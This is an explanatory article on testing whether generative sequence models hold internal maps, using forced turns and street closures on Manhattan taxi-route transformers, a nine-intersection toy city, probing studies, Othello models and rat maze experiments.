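# Testing generative models on slightly changed environments: what detours and road closures show about a model's internal map

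## What is a world model, and why test it by changing the world?

A world model is an internal representation of an environment's states and of how actions lead from one state to the next. Psychology, robotics and machine learning all use versions of the idea. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 imagined an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of outside reality in its head and tries out actions there first. AI researchers now mostly ask whether a neural network trained only to continue sequences (of words, game moves or turns on a taxi ride) develops a world model without anyone building one in.

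Ordinary performance is a poor guide to whether a network has a world model. A network may give correct directions across a city because it contains something like a street map, or because it has stored many routes that happen to work. One way to tell the two apart is a perturbation, a deliberate, limited change to a known environment or to the course of a task in it. Researchers already use this method to study animal navigation. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) describes efficient detours and shortcuts as hallmarks of a "cognitive map", the psychologists' name for an internal representation of space. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known use of the method on AI. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models,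 on Manhattan taxi rides. When they replaced about one turn in a hundred, one model's rate of valid trips fell from 99% to 69%.

### Next turns, states and legal moves

The taxi models are generative sequence models. Such a model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In a language model a token is a word or a piece of one; in the taxi case it is usually a single turn, such as "E" for east. Training consists of next-token prediction. Nobody labels the data by hand: as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, each token in a sequence serves as the label for the tokens before it, and training adjusts the network to predict that token better. Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of a whole sequence:

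P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

This objective doesn't include streets or maps. A good prediction of the next turn gets the same score however the network arrived at it.

Turning these probabilities into a route requires a rule for choosing each token. The simplest is greedy decoding, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as selecting, at each step, the token with the highest predicted probability. The chosen token is added to the sequence and the process repeats. In the taxi data, every sequence consists of an origin, a destination, compass directions and a special end token, in that order, so Vafa and colleagues could give a model the first two tokens and let greedy decoding produce the rest.

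The state is everything about the present situation that determines what may follow. For a taxi, that means the current intersection and the destination, which matters because the end token is correct only there. The route taken so far doesn't matter. A legal move is one that the true environment allows from the current state, such as a turn into a street that exists. A valid trip uses only legal moves and ends at the requested destination.

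A street network is a deterministic finite automaton because it has finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. Such an automaton is usually written as (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F). Q is the set of states and Σ the set of tokens. The transition function δ takes a state and a token and returns exactly one next state, which makes the automaton deterministic. The automaton starts in q₀, and F is the set of states it accepts. Vafa and colleagues add a "reject" state that has no way out. They send every illegal move there and accept all the other states. The automaton therefore accepts a sequence as valid if it never enters "reject".

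### Nine intersections

A city small enough to check by hand is useful here. North is up, and every street runs both ways.

```
1 --- 2 --- 3
|     |     |
4 --- 5 --- 6
|     |     |
7 --- 8 --- 9
```

Nine possible positions and nine possible destinations make 81 states, plus one for a finished trip. (The same construction on the 4,580 intersections of the Manhattan graph gives about 21 million.) For a taxi at 8 on its way to 3, the transition function contains these entries, among others:

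- δ((8, 3), E) = (9, 3)
- δ((8, 3), N) = (5, 3)
- δ((8, 3), S) = reject, because no street runs south from 8
- δ((8, 3), end) = reject, because the taxi is not yet at 3

Two hypothetical models of this city, a route memoriser and a map holder, choose moves differently. The route memoriser stores one shortest route for each of the 72 possible trips. At step n, it outputs the nth move of the stored route, without tracking where the taxi is. The map holder stores the table of streets, calculates the current intersection from the moves so far, and outputs a move that brings the taxi closer to its destination. If an east–west move and a north–south move are equally good, it outputs the east–west one. If the memoriser's stored routes follow the same rule, the two models output identical tokens on all 72 trips and both score 100%, so retesting them on those trips can't distinguish them.

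On the trip from 7 to 3, both models output E, E, N, N if left alone, passing through 8, 9 and 6. This time the tester makes one forced turn, replacing the model's choice with another legal move while the map stays the same. At 8, both models output E, but the tester enters N instead, and the taxi goes to 5.

| Move | Route memoriser | Map holder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E, to 8 | E, to 8 |
| 2 (forced) | N in place of E, to 5 | N in place of E, to 5 |
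| 3 | N, to 2 | E, to 6 |
| 4 | N, where there is no street | N, to 3 |

The memoriser carries on with the third and fourth moves of a route that the taxi has left. Its third move is legal only because a street happens to run north from 5. A tester who checked only the move after the forced turn would have seen nothing wrong.

The memoriser can also fail when every turn follows a real street. If the tester had forced W at 8, sending the taxi back to 7, the memoriser would have output N, N and then the end token at intersection 1. That trip is invalid because it ends at the wrong intersection. The map holder would have started again from 7 with E, E, N, N.

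Real networks probably don't fit either kind exactly, but one study found a similar contrast. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) trained networks with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on grid environments. The network that learned to predict steps in random walks developed a map-like representation of the space. The networks that learned to generate shortest paths came to depend on the sequence of directions instead, at every layer.

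De Cothi and colleagues found a similar difference between simulated agents in a maze with movable sections. Agents that had learned only which action works best in each place, and not how the places connect, tended to stay in the same region when a barrier blocked their usual route. They often failed if the new path first led away from the goal. Agents with a model of the maze generally took better routes, but they also had to explore at length after the layout changed, because their model was out of date.

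### Unseen trips and unfamiliar ones

The usual safeguard against memorisation is to test a model on examples it never saw in training. Vafa and colleagues did this by ensuring that no pair of origin and destination appeared in both their training and their test data. Such a test works well for detecting a plain lookup table. If the memoriser had seen only 60 of the 72 trips, its table would have no entries for the other 12, and it would fail a test on those.

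But the 72 routes follow a pattern, and a model could store that pattern instead of the routes. The recipe is to go east or west by the difference between the origin's and destination's columns, then north or south by the difference between their rows. This gets all 12 missing trips right. It uses some geography, the location of each intersection, but doesn't keep track of where the taxi is now, so after the forced turn at 8 it produces the same useless N, N.

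The held-out trips come from the same distribution as the training trips. The training distribution is the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs. A trip can be new to the model and still be typical of that range. Anything outside the range is out of distribution.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference with a toy example. A small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. It did no better than guessing on pictures where position no longer predicted the shape, because it had learned the positions rather than the shapes. The paper points out that shape, position and even the number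 of white pixels (moons are smaller) would all have solved the original task. A test drawn from the training distribution cannot show which of these rules a network has learned.

A forced turn takes the taxi out of distribution in this way. None of the 72 stored routes goes from 7 to 3 starting with E, N, although both turns are legal and the streets have not changed. The size of the shift depends on the training data. It is much smaller for a model trained on aimless wandering, which includes many odd beginnings.

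### Reading a position from inside the network

Researchers also look for the map inside the network. Their standard tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output). Vafa and colleagues trained one to read the taxi's current intersection from the last layer of their models, and it was right more than 90% of the time.

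This evidence is limited. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the model and the probe learn separately, so the probe's score doesn't show whether the model uses the information for its own predictions.

The route memoriser stores a route and a step number. On an undisturbed trip, these determine the taxi's position, so a probe trained on such trips could read the current intersection perfectly even though the model never tracks position. After the forced turn at 8, the probe would report 9 while the taxi was at 5. Belinkov also reviews experiments in which a flexible enough probe scored well by memorising its training examples, and others in which a probe could read off a property that was of no use in the model's task. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still warn that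 researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information.

A better check is to change the activations and watch the output. When the map holder is at 8 and heading to 3, its next move is E. If we overwrite the 8 in its record of position with a 6 and change nothing else, the next move should become N. If it stays E, then whatever the probe was reading did not determine the turn. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) made such edits to one of the Manhattan models and found that it uses the position they had decoded.

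### Has it learned the rules, and will it work?

Researchers disagree about whether "having a world model" is a fact about a network's outputs or its insides. Vafa and colleagues define success by outputs: a model has recovered the automaton if the sequences it can generate are exactly the valid ones. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, want a simple function that leads from the activations to a simplified state of the world, and they refuse to count accuracy by itself. Their example is a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, which nobody would usefully describe as having a model of the game. (Their definition covers only the representation of states and leaves the effects of actions for later work. For a city, that would be the intersections without the streets.)

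The disagreement involves two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the model has learned the rules of its environment, and the other is whether it will work when conditions change. The answers can differ, as the nine intersections show, so surviving a forced turn doesn't prove that the model has a map, and failing doesn't prove that it lacks one.

A model could hold the complete table of streets and plan a correct route on it, but then track its position by assuming that it made each planned move. After the forced turn at 8, its internal position would be 9 and it would output N, N, exactly as the memoriser does. It fails at localisation, which means keeping track of where one is on the map, even though its map is complete. Beckmann and colleagues argue that representing the streets, tracking one's position and heading for a goal are separate capacities, and that a model's behaviour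 alone cannot show which of them has failed.

A model can also handle forced turns without having a map. A table that lists a good next move after every possible history of up to ten moves would handle any forced turn within that length, yet it would contain no rule about how streets connect. For nine intersections, the table needs a few million entries, which a computer can easily store. Manhattan has too many possible histories for such a table, so handling forced turns there is much better evidence of a map than handling them with only nine intersections.

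Whether a model works also depends on what changes. The map holder handles every forced turn in the little city. But if someone closes the street between 5 and 6 and the stored table isn't updated, the map holder at 5 heading for 3 will still go E, into the closed street.

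## What happened when models trained on Manhattan taxi rides were forced off their routes?

Vafa and colleagues trained their models on routes they built from records of real taxi rides. New York's Taxi & Limousine Commission had published where each ride started and ended but not the route the driver took, so the researchers worked out the streets in between. They took about 15 million rides from the first three months of 2014, dropped duplicates and rides outside Manhattan, and kept 3,358,737. They matched each pickup and drop-off to the nearest intersection on a digital street map.

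The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A street here is a one-way link between neighbouring intersections, so a two-way block counts as two streets. Each link has one of eight compass labels (N, NE, E and so on), and no intersection has two exits with the same label, so an intersection and the label of one of its exits determine the next intersection. The median intersection has two legal exits.

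Each trip is written as tokens for the origin, destination, turns and end, in that order, so the trip from 7 to 3 in the nine-intersection city would be "7 3 E E N N end". The tokens don't include the intersections along the way, but anyone with a map could work out the taxi's position from the origin and the turns so far. The researchers excluded trips that visit fewer than three intersections or are longer than 100 tokens.

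### Three sets of routes

The researchers made three training sets, each with a different kind of route. The first contains the shortest path for each taxi ride, found with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for this task. After they removed duplicates, 2.9 million trips remained, covering about 14% of all possible pairs of origin and destination. The average trip has 38 turns. Each pair in the set has exactly one route, so there are no examples of a taxi straying and finding its way back.

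The second set, noisy shortest paths, imitates traffic. The researchers lengthened every street by a random amount, drawn from a gamma distribution whose average is the street's own length, and calculated the shortest paths again. They did this 50 times, with new random amounts each time. A street grid offers many routes of nearly equal length between two points, so a little noise often changes which one is shortest. The second set therefore has 31 million different trips, about ten times as many as the first.

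The third set, random walks, doesn't use the taxi records. Each trip starts at a random intersection, has a random length between 3 and 100, and takes a random legal exit at each intersection. Its destination is wherever it stops. The researchers generated 91 million of these trips. Random walks often double back, so they don't get far. Beckmann and colleagues measured a median of 9 moves between origin and destination in this data, although the average walk lasts about 49.

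A model can learn from aimless walks how to reach a destination because the destination token carries information about the turns that lead there. Among walks that pass through an intersection and stop soon afterwards a few blocks to the north, more leave by the northern exit than by an exit that leads away. A model that predicts turns well has to learn this difference, and greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely turn, can make steady progress even when the difference is small.

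For each set, the researchers trained two transformers with the GPT-2 design, one with 89.3 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 1.5 billion. They analysed whichever did better on held-out data, which was the smaller model for shortest paths and the larger one for the other two sets.

| Training routes | Trips | Tokens | Parameters | Layers | Passes through the data |
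|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89.3 million | 12 | until it overfitted; best version kept |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 48 | 5 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 48 | 1 |

### Undisturbed trips

When nothing forced them off their routes, the shortest-path and random-walk models, using greedy decoding, produced valid trips for 99% of unseen origin-destination pairs, and the noisy-shortest-path model did so for 96%. The shortest-path model found the true shortest path 97% of the time, and 94% of the noisy-shortest-path model's routes were a shortest path on one of the 50 noisy maps.

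The random-walk model learned from routes that wander, so efficiency isn't a fair standard for it. Beckmann and colleagues tested it on starting points and destinations 10 to 25 moves apart, sampling each turn from the model's own probabilities. It ended at the destination on about 95% of trips, and those trips were on average 3.7 times as long as necessary.

The high scores also depend on which trips the tester asks for. Vafa and colleagues drew 6,400 pairs of start and end points from the whole map, rather than sampling them the way the training trips were sampled. Even with no forced turns, 25% of the shortest-path model's routes were invalid, as were 35% of the noisy-shortest-path model's and 20% of the random-walk model's. On pairs that resembled the training data, each model got more than 95% right.

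Distance probably accounts for some of that drop. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a later study that trains on random walks through the same map, limits its test pairs to 50 steps, while Vafa and colleagues allowed up to 100. The stated reason is that random walks teach a model little about planning long routes, so a failure on a distant pair may have nothing to do with the model's internal map.

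### How the tester forces a turn

The detour test uses ordinary test pairs, but the tester overrides each turn with probability p, the test's only setting.

1. The tester gives the model an origin and a destination from the test set.
2. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the most probable one becomes its proposal.
3. With probability p, the tester discards the proposal and puts a legal turn in its place. In the random version, chance decides which legal turn. In the adversarial version, it is the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability.
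4. The tester may force only a turn that leaves some route to the destination within the limit of 100 moves.
5. The turn joins the sequence, and the model proposes the next one.

Suppose a taxi at 8 in the nine-intersection city is heading for 3, and the model gives east a probability of 70%, north 29% and west 1%. The random version might send the taxi down any street leading out of 8. The adversarial version sends it west, back to 7.

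The forced turn appears in the sequence like any other turn, so the model has the full record of what the taxi did. A program with the true map would calculate the taxi's new position and finish every trip, because the fourth rule guarantees that a route exists.

Some of the "forced" turns change nothing. At an intersection with a single exit, the least likely legal turn is also the only one. In the random version, the draw may include the model's own proposal, since the description doesn't exclude it. At an intersection with two exits, the model would then get the turn it proposed half the time. The random version may therefore be milder than its values of p suggest. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which reuses the test at p = 1% on models trained on shortest paths, avoids this problem by forcing only legal turns other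 than the model's first choice.

### Results

The table gives the percentage of valid trips at each value of p, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Version | Model | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 99 (1) | 69 (5) | 8 (3) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Random | Noisy shortest paths | 96 (2) | 52 (5) | 3 (2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Random | Random walks | 99 (1) | 99 (1) | 100 (0) | 97 (2) | 74 (4) |
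| Adversarial | Shortest paths | 99 (1) | 66 (5) | 6 (2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Adversarial | Noisy shortest paths | 96 (2) | 64 (5) | 4 (2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Adversarial | Random walks | 99 (1) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 93 (3) | 51 (5) |
| Either | True map | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When each turn has a 1% chance of being forced, the shortest-path model fails to complete about a third of its trips, roughly the share of 38-turn trips that have at least one forced turn. It fails on more than nine in ten trips at 10% and completes none at 50%. The noisy-shortest-path model does no better, even though it is about 17 times as large and trained on ten times as many trips. Some variety in the training routes was evidently not enough to prevent these failures.

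The same treatment hardly affects the random-walk model. With 10% of its turns forced, it completes every trip in both versions. With half forced, it completes 97% of trips in one version and 93% in the other. It fails often only when 75% are forced.

For the two models trained on shortest paths, it makes little difference whether the tester picks the forced turn at random or picks the worst one (the adversarial version). At p = 1%, the shortest-path model scores 69% in the random version and 66% in the adversarial one, well within the margin of error. The noisy-shortest-path model scores higher in the adversarial version, 64% against 52%, though a gap of that size could be chance. The random-walk model does worse in the adversarial version only under heavy interference. At p = 75%, it completes 74% of trips in the random version and 51% in the adversarial one.

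In the 75% column, the tester chooses three turns in four, and in the adversarial version these turns nearly always lead away from the destination. Beckmann and colleagues followed 10,000 such trips by the random-walk model and found that after 60 moves the taxi was typically about 30 moves from its destination. Trips are limited to 100 moves, so the tester has to stop forcing turns once the taxi has only just enough moves left to get there. The model then drives the rest of the way alone. It arrived and stopped correctly on 63.6% of these trips, made an illegal move on 25.6%, and stopped in the wrong place on 10.7%.

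### How exact are these numbers?

The standard errors are consistent with about 100 trips per cell. With so few trips, the true rate behind a score of zero could be as high as about 3%, and a score near 50% could easily be off by 10 points.

Another version of the paper by Vafa and colleagues reports somewhat different results. In that version, the shortest-path model gets 67% and 63% at p = 1%, and the random-walk model gets 80% and 66% at p = 75%. The biggest difference is for the noisy-shortest-path model with random forced turns at p = 1%, which scores 74% there and 52% in the table above. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the models or the test probably differed too.

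Beckmann and colleagues reran the original code on the released models, using 1,000 trips each and the harshest setting, adversarial at 75%. The shortest-path model completed 0.0% of trips, the noisy-shortest-path model 0.2% and the random-walk model 63.1%. The last figure is well above the 51% in the table and close to the 66% in the paper's other version. The rerun supports the large gap between the random-walk model and the other two, but a ten-point difference within one row of the table is too small to be reliable evidence.

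### Could something other than the routes explain the gulf?

Model size alone can't explain the difference between the noisy-shortest-path and random-walk models, because both have the same architecture and 1.5 billion parameters. The total amount of training doesn't explain it either, since the noisy-shortest-path model processed more tokens over its five passes, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion for the random-walk model. But the random-walk model had nearly three times as much distinct material, so the variety of the routes is the obvious candidate.

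The test trips may also have differed between models. The paper says only that the pairs came from "the test set". If each model was tested on pairs held out from its own data, the random-walk model had much shorter trips, with a median of 9 moves compared with an average of 38 for the shortest-path model. At p = 1%, a shorter trip gives the tester fewer chances to force a detour, so some of the random-walk model's advantage in that column could be due to trip length.

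It can't explain the rest of the table. When 10% of turns are forced, a 38-turn trip has about four forced turns, and the shortest-path model almost always fails. When 50% are forced, a 9-turn trip has four or five, and more once detours lengthen the trip, but the random-walk model nearly always reaches its destination.

Vafa and colleagues got a similar result when they ran the same procedure on two existing models of Othello, a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. One model was trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both produced only valid games when left undisturbed. When the tester replaced 1% of moves with random legal ones, the championship model's share of valid games fell to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 5%. The synthetic-data model stayed at 96% or higher at every rate up to 50%, in both versions of the test. The difference among the taxi models is therefore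 unlikely to be specific to Manhattan.

### What the researchers concluded

Vafa and colleagues attribute the detour results to bad maps. They had already judged the models to be "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City", based on two consistency tests, called compression and distinction, and on street maps they reconstructed from the models' routes. They argue that a model without the true map can do the task it was trained for and still be fragile when the task changes slightly. As support, they point out that the random-walk model did best on the consistency tests and also handled forced turns best.

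This support is limited because two of the three taxi models behave almost identically, so the agreement rests largely on the contrast between the random-walk model and the other two. The models also differ in their training routes, which could affect both scores without one causing the other. After a single wrong turn, a model trained only on shortest paths has to continue a kind of sequence that was not in its training data, whatever map it may have.

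The random-walk model also complicates the argument, because it completed 97% of its trips when the tester replaced half its turns at random, even though the researchers judged its map incoherent too. Either the faults in its map rarely affect such trips, or the consistency tests measure something other than faults in the map. The detour table alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Press coverage described the differences between the models less carefully. *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), a news article from MIT, where several of the researchers worked, reports that detours caused all the navigation models to fail. That fits the two models trained on shortest paths, but the third kept working until the tester was choosing most of its turns. The article also quotes Vafa as saying that accuracy drops to 67% "if we close just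 1 percent of the possible streets", although the detour procedure never removes a street from the map.

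## Is a forced turn the same as a closed street?

A closed street changes the city, while a forced turn changes only one taxi's route. Press reports describe the Manhattan result as if streets had closed. MIT's article describes the researchers "adding detours to the map of New York City", and Quanta Magazine describes them "randomly blocking 1% of the streets". In the procedure Vafa and colleagues describe, the 1% refers to turns, and every street stays open. Beckmann and colleagues, who ran the original benchmark code, describe the same kind of rule.

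A forced turn is more like a missed turn than a closed street. Forced turns and closures are easy to confuse because Vafa and colleagues call forced turns "detours" and ask readers to picture a driver who faces them. Drivers usually face detours because a road is shut. After a missed turn, a satnav calculates a new route from the new position, using a map that is still correct. But if a road has closed and nobody has updated the satnav, it directs the driver to the barrier, even if its map was accurate the day before.

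Forced turns and closed streets also differ in smaller ways. A forced turn lasts for one move, so the taxi can come back and take the street the model proposed, while a closed street stays closed. But a closed street lets the model choose among the other exits, whereas a forced turn may send the taxi directly away from its destination. Forced turns can even help a model, because illegal proposals don't count against it when the tester discards them. At p = 75%, that happens to about three in four of its illegal proposals.

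Quanta adds that a model with a consistent street map "could have easily rerouted around the obstructions". This is right for forced turns if the model also keeps track of its position, but for closed streets it depends on whether the model can get information about the closure.

### Four ways to disturb a trip

There are at least four ways to test how a model copes with a disturbance. The table gives the score each test would produce for a model that has a perfect map of the original city, tracks its position and plans correctly, assuming that a route to the destination remains.

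| Design | What the tester does | What the model finds out | Score with a perfect old map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced turns | Replaces some turns with other legal ones | Which turns the taxi took | 100% |
| Silent closure | Removes streets and ends the trip if the taxi tries to enter one | Nothing | Fails every trip whose route uses a removed street |
| Announced closure | Removes streets and lists them before the trip | Which streets are gone | 100% if the model can apply the list to its map |
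| Discovered closure | Removes streets, but lets the taxi try another exit | That a particular move failed | 100% if the model remembers the failed move and plans around it |

The nine-intersection city has 12 streets and 72 possible trips, which average 2 moves each. The map holder always goes east or west first, which spreads the 144 moves evenly over the streets, at 12 moves per street. No trip uses the same street twice, so silently closing any one street stops exactly 12 trips and lowers the map holder's score from 100% to 83%.

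The route memoriser's score also falls to 83%. It outputs the same routes as the map holder on undisturbed trips, so its routes use the closed street on the same 12 trips. A silent closure therefore can't distinguish a model that has a map of the city from one that has stored a list of routes, although a single forced turn could, as the trip from 7 to 3 showed.

Announcing the closure to the model avoids this problem, but the taxi models have no tokens for a statement like "the street between 5 and 6 is closed." Someone would first have to add new tokens and train the model on trips that use them. If the model then failed, the cause might be that it hadn't learned what the new tokens mean, rather than a flaw in its map.

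With a discovered closure, a perfect map can still lead to a failed trip. Suppose the street between 5 and 2 is closed and a taxi at 8 is heading for 2. The map holder goes N to 5 and tries N again, which fails, so it takes another exit, E to 6. On its old map, W and N both bring the taxi one step closer to 2. It breaks ties in favor of east–west moves, so it goes W, back to 5. If it keeps no record of the failed move, it will shuttle between 5 and 6 until it runs out of moves. If it deletes the closed street from its table, it will go N from 6 to 3 and then W to 2.

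A tester could run a crude version of this on the taxi models by excluding closed streets when picking the most probable turn. The model would then never enter a closed street, but its input wouldn't show why its first choice was rejected. This would amount to a forced turn wherever its route met a closure, except that the substitute would be the model's own second choice.

### What 1% does to a trip

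Vafa and colleagues publish enough about their training data to estimate roughly how many trips a 1% disturbance affects. Shortest-path trips average 38 moves in the training set and 38.6 in the held-out set of 1,000 trips.

If each turn has probability p of being forced, the chance that a trip of L moves has no forced turns is

u = (1 − p)^L

For p = 0.01 and L = 38, u is about 0.68, so about 68% of trips have no forced turns and 32% have at least one.

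The same arithmetic applies to a silent closure. Removing 1% of the 9,846 streets at random closes 98 of them. A route that uses 38 different streets has about a 68% chance of avoiding every closed street, so a model with a perfect map of the old city would complete about 68% of such trips and drive into a closed street on the rest.

According to the quotation in MIT's article, the model was 67% accurate after 1% of streets were closed. If the test had in fact closed streets, and the model had no way to learn which ones, it would have done about as well as a perfect map could, so the result would not be evidence against its map.

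With forced turns, however, a perfect map scores 100%, so a score in the high sixties is poor. The shortest-path model completes 99% of undisturbed trips. If r is the share of disturbed trips that it completes, then

score = 0.99u + r(1 − u)

A model that failed every disturbed trip would score 0.99 × 0.68, or about 67%. Vafa and colleagues measured 69% for random forced turns and 66% for adversarial ones, which suggests that almost every trip with a forced turn failed. But they ran only about 100 trips for each figure, so the score has a standard error of about 5 points, and r, the share of disturbances the model recovers from, has one of about 16 points. From these figures alone, the model might have recovered from a quarter of its disturbances.

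*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* reports a more precise figure, from 1,000 trials of a similar model trained on shortest paths. The model completed 99.3% of undisturbed trips and 69.2% (standard error 1.6 points) when each turn had a 1% chance of being forced. With these results, the formula gives an r of about 4%, and values above 15% are unlikely.

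Trip length also helps to explain why the noisy-shortest-path model scored only 52% in the detour table with random forced turns at p = 1%, well below the much smaller shortest-path model. Its training trips average 52 moves, probably because long trips have more near-shortest routes, so fewer of them are removed as duplicates. Only 59% of trips that long would avoid a forced turn. If the model failed all the others, it would score about 57%, which lies between its two measured scores of 52% and 64%. The low score therefore doesn't show that it handles a forced turn worse than the smaller model does, and both nearly always fail after one.

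The estimate supports the opposite conclusion for the random-walk model. The median distance in its training data is 9 moves. Even if every test trip were that short, 61% of them would have at least one forced turn at p = 10%. The model completed every trip at that setting, so it must have recovered from nearly all of its forced turns.

A silent closure could have reversed this ranking, because longer routes are more likely to include a closed street. The random-walk model copes best with forced turns but might well have come last, since its trips are on average 3.7 times as long as necessary when it samples its turns. Between two points 15 moves apart, a shortest route has an 86% chance of avoiding the closed streets. A route 3.7 times as long would have about a 57% chance if it never used the same street twice, and a somewhat better chance if it did.

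### How far to trust the estimate

The formula treats each turn as a separate draw, which closely matches the procedure. The tester must keep the destination within reach, but at p = 1% this rule will seldom prevent a forced turn. Forced turns also make trips longer, but this doesn't affect the calculation because it covers only trips without forced turns, where the model follows its own route throughout.

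Using the average length for every trip makes u slightly too low, because short trips raise the escape rate more than long trips lower it. If trip lengths have a standard deviation of 20 moves, for example, u rises from 68% to about 70%. That would account for all of the 69.2% in the more precise experiment, and r would be zero. The problem is more serious at p = 10%, where a 38-move trip has a 2% chance of escaping but a 10-move trip has a 35% chance. A few short trips could therefore account for most of the shortest-path model's 8%.

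Forced turns that don't change the route also raise u. If a fifth of the intersections on a typical route had only one exit, the effective rate of forced turns would be 0.8%, and 74% of trips would be undisturbed. The effect would be larger if forced turns were drawn at random from all exits, including the one the model chose. With two exits at every intersection, the effective rate would then be 0.5%, and about 83% of trips would be undisturbed.

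The random draw probably left out the model's own choice. If it had included that choice, 83% of trips would have been undisturbed, and a model that completes 99% of undisturbed trips couldn't have scored much below 82%, however badly it did on the rest. The shortest-path model scored 69% in the random version, more than two standard errors lower. It scored about the same in the adversarial version, where the substitute differs from the model's choice whenever there is another legal exit.

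The 68% estimate for closures is an average over many random selections of 98 streets. Trips share streets, especially on the main avenues, so one unlucky selection could stop many trips at once and give a noticeably different score. Some closures would also make a destination unreachable. The Manhattan graph has only about 2.15 exits per intersection, and closing the sole exit from an intersection strands every taxi there. No map could make those trips possible, so a tester should drop them before scoring an announced or discovered closure.

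### How small is a small change?

The effect of a "1% change" depends on what it is 1% of. Closing one street in the nine-intersection city removes 8% of its streets and affects 17% of its trips. Closing one street in Manhattan removes 0.01% of the streets and affects about one 38-move trip in 260, if traffic is spread evenly. Forcing 1% of turns affects 32% of 38-move trips and 41% of 52-move trips. Forcing 10% affects 98% of 38-move trips, so raising p further mostly adds disturbances to trips that already have one.

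How far a sequence is from a network's training distribution may matter more than any of these percentages, and counting forced turns doesn't measure that distance. For the shortest-path model, a forced turn almost always produces a kind of sequence that its training data doesn't contain. For the model trained on random walks, a forced turn is routine, because at an intersection with two exits it was about as common in the training data as the turn the model would have chosen.

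Enough forced turns will take even the random-walk model into unfamiliar situations. Beckmann and colleagues counted how often a taxi had already made at least 40 moves and still had at least 20 to go. This was true of 0.4% of positions on held-out trips like those in training, and of 32.3% of positions when the tester forced the least likely legal turn 75% of the time. Each forced turn was legal and the map never changed, but the trips as a whole were unlike almost all of those in training.

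A score after a "small" disturbance is hard to interpret without the number of streets or turns changed, the length of the trips, the share of trips affected, and a measure of how unusual the disturbed trips are in the training data. The first three are easy to report, but the fourth requires access to the data, or at least to the probabilities the model assigns to the turns.

### Blocked paths in rat experiments

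Using a blocked path to tell a map from a habit goes back to the American psychologist Edward Tolman. In an experiment that he summarised in 1948, rats first learned a path to food. The experimenters then blocked that path and offered others that fanned out in different directions. According to an account published by the radio station WVAS (2013), rats that had learned only which behaviour led to a reward should have taken one of the paths most like the old one, numbered 9 and 10, whereas rats with something like a map should have taken a path that pointed towards the food, such as path 6.

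Path 6 was the most popular choice, though only about a third of the rats took it, and several later experiments did not reproduce the preference. The design, which has held up better than the result, is a discovered closure, meaning that the rat finds the old path blocked and then chooses again. The experimenters studied that second choice and didn't count the first, unsuccessful run as an error. If they had ended the trial at the barrier, every rat would have failed, whether or not it had a map.

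### New rewards and new connections

Later work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, distinguishes two kinds of change. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that tests them separately. People first saw two sequences of three stimuli, and each sequence ended in a reward of a different size. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with one of two changes. In "reward revaluation", the experimenters swapped the two rewards. In "transition revaluation", they swapped the third stimuli, and each kept its original reward. Finally, people chose between the two opening stimuli, which they had not seen since the change.

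To choose well, people had to connect what they had just learned about the end of a sequence with what they remembered about its beginning. For a taxi, reward revaluation corresponds to a change of destination, and transition revaluation to a change in where a street leads.

Some agents can handle the first change but not the second. One example is an agent that uses the successor representation, a table of where it tends to end up from each starting point. *Reward Bases* sets out the mathematics. Let r be the list of rewards in each state, T the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the agent's current habits, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value V of each state is its own reward plus the discounted rewards that follow:

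V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r = Mr

I is the identity matrix, which leaves r unchanged. M is the successor representation. If the rewards change, the agent multiplies the same M by the new r and gets the correct values at once. But M was built from T, so if the connections change, M is out of date.

Suppose a taxi in the nine-intersection city habitually drives from 4 through 5 to 6, and γ is 0.9. The row of M for intersection 4 contains 1 for 4 itself, 0.9 for 5 and 0.81 for 6. With a reward of 10 at 6, the value of being at 4 is 8.1. If the reward moves to 5, the value becomes 9 without any new driving.

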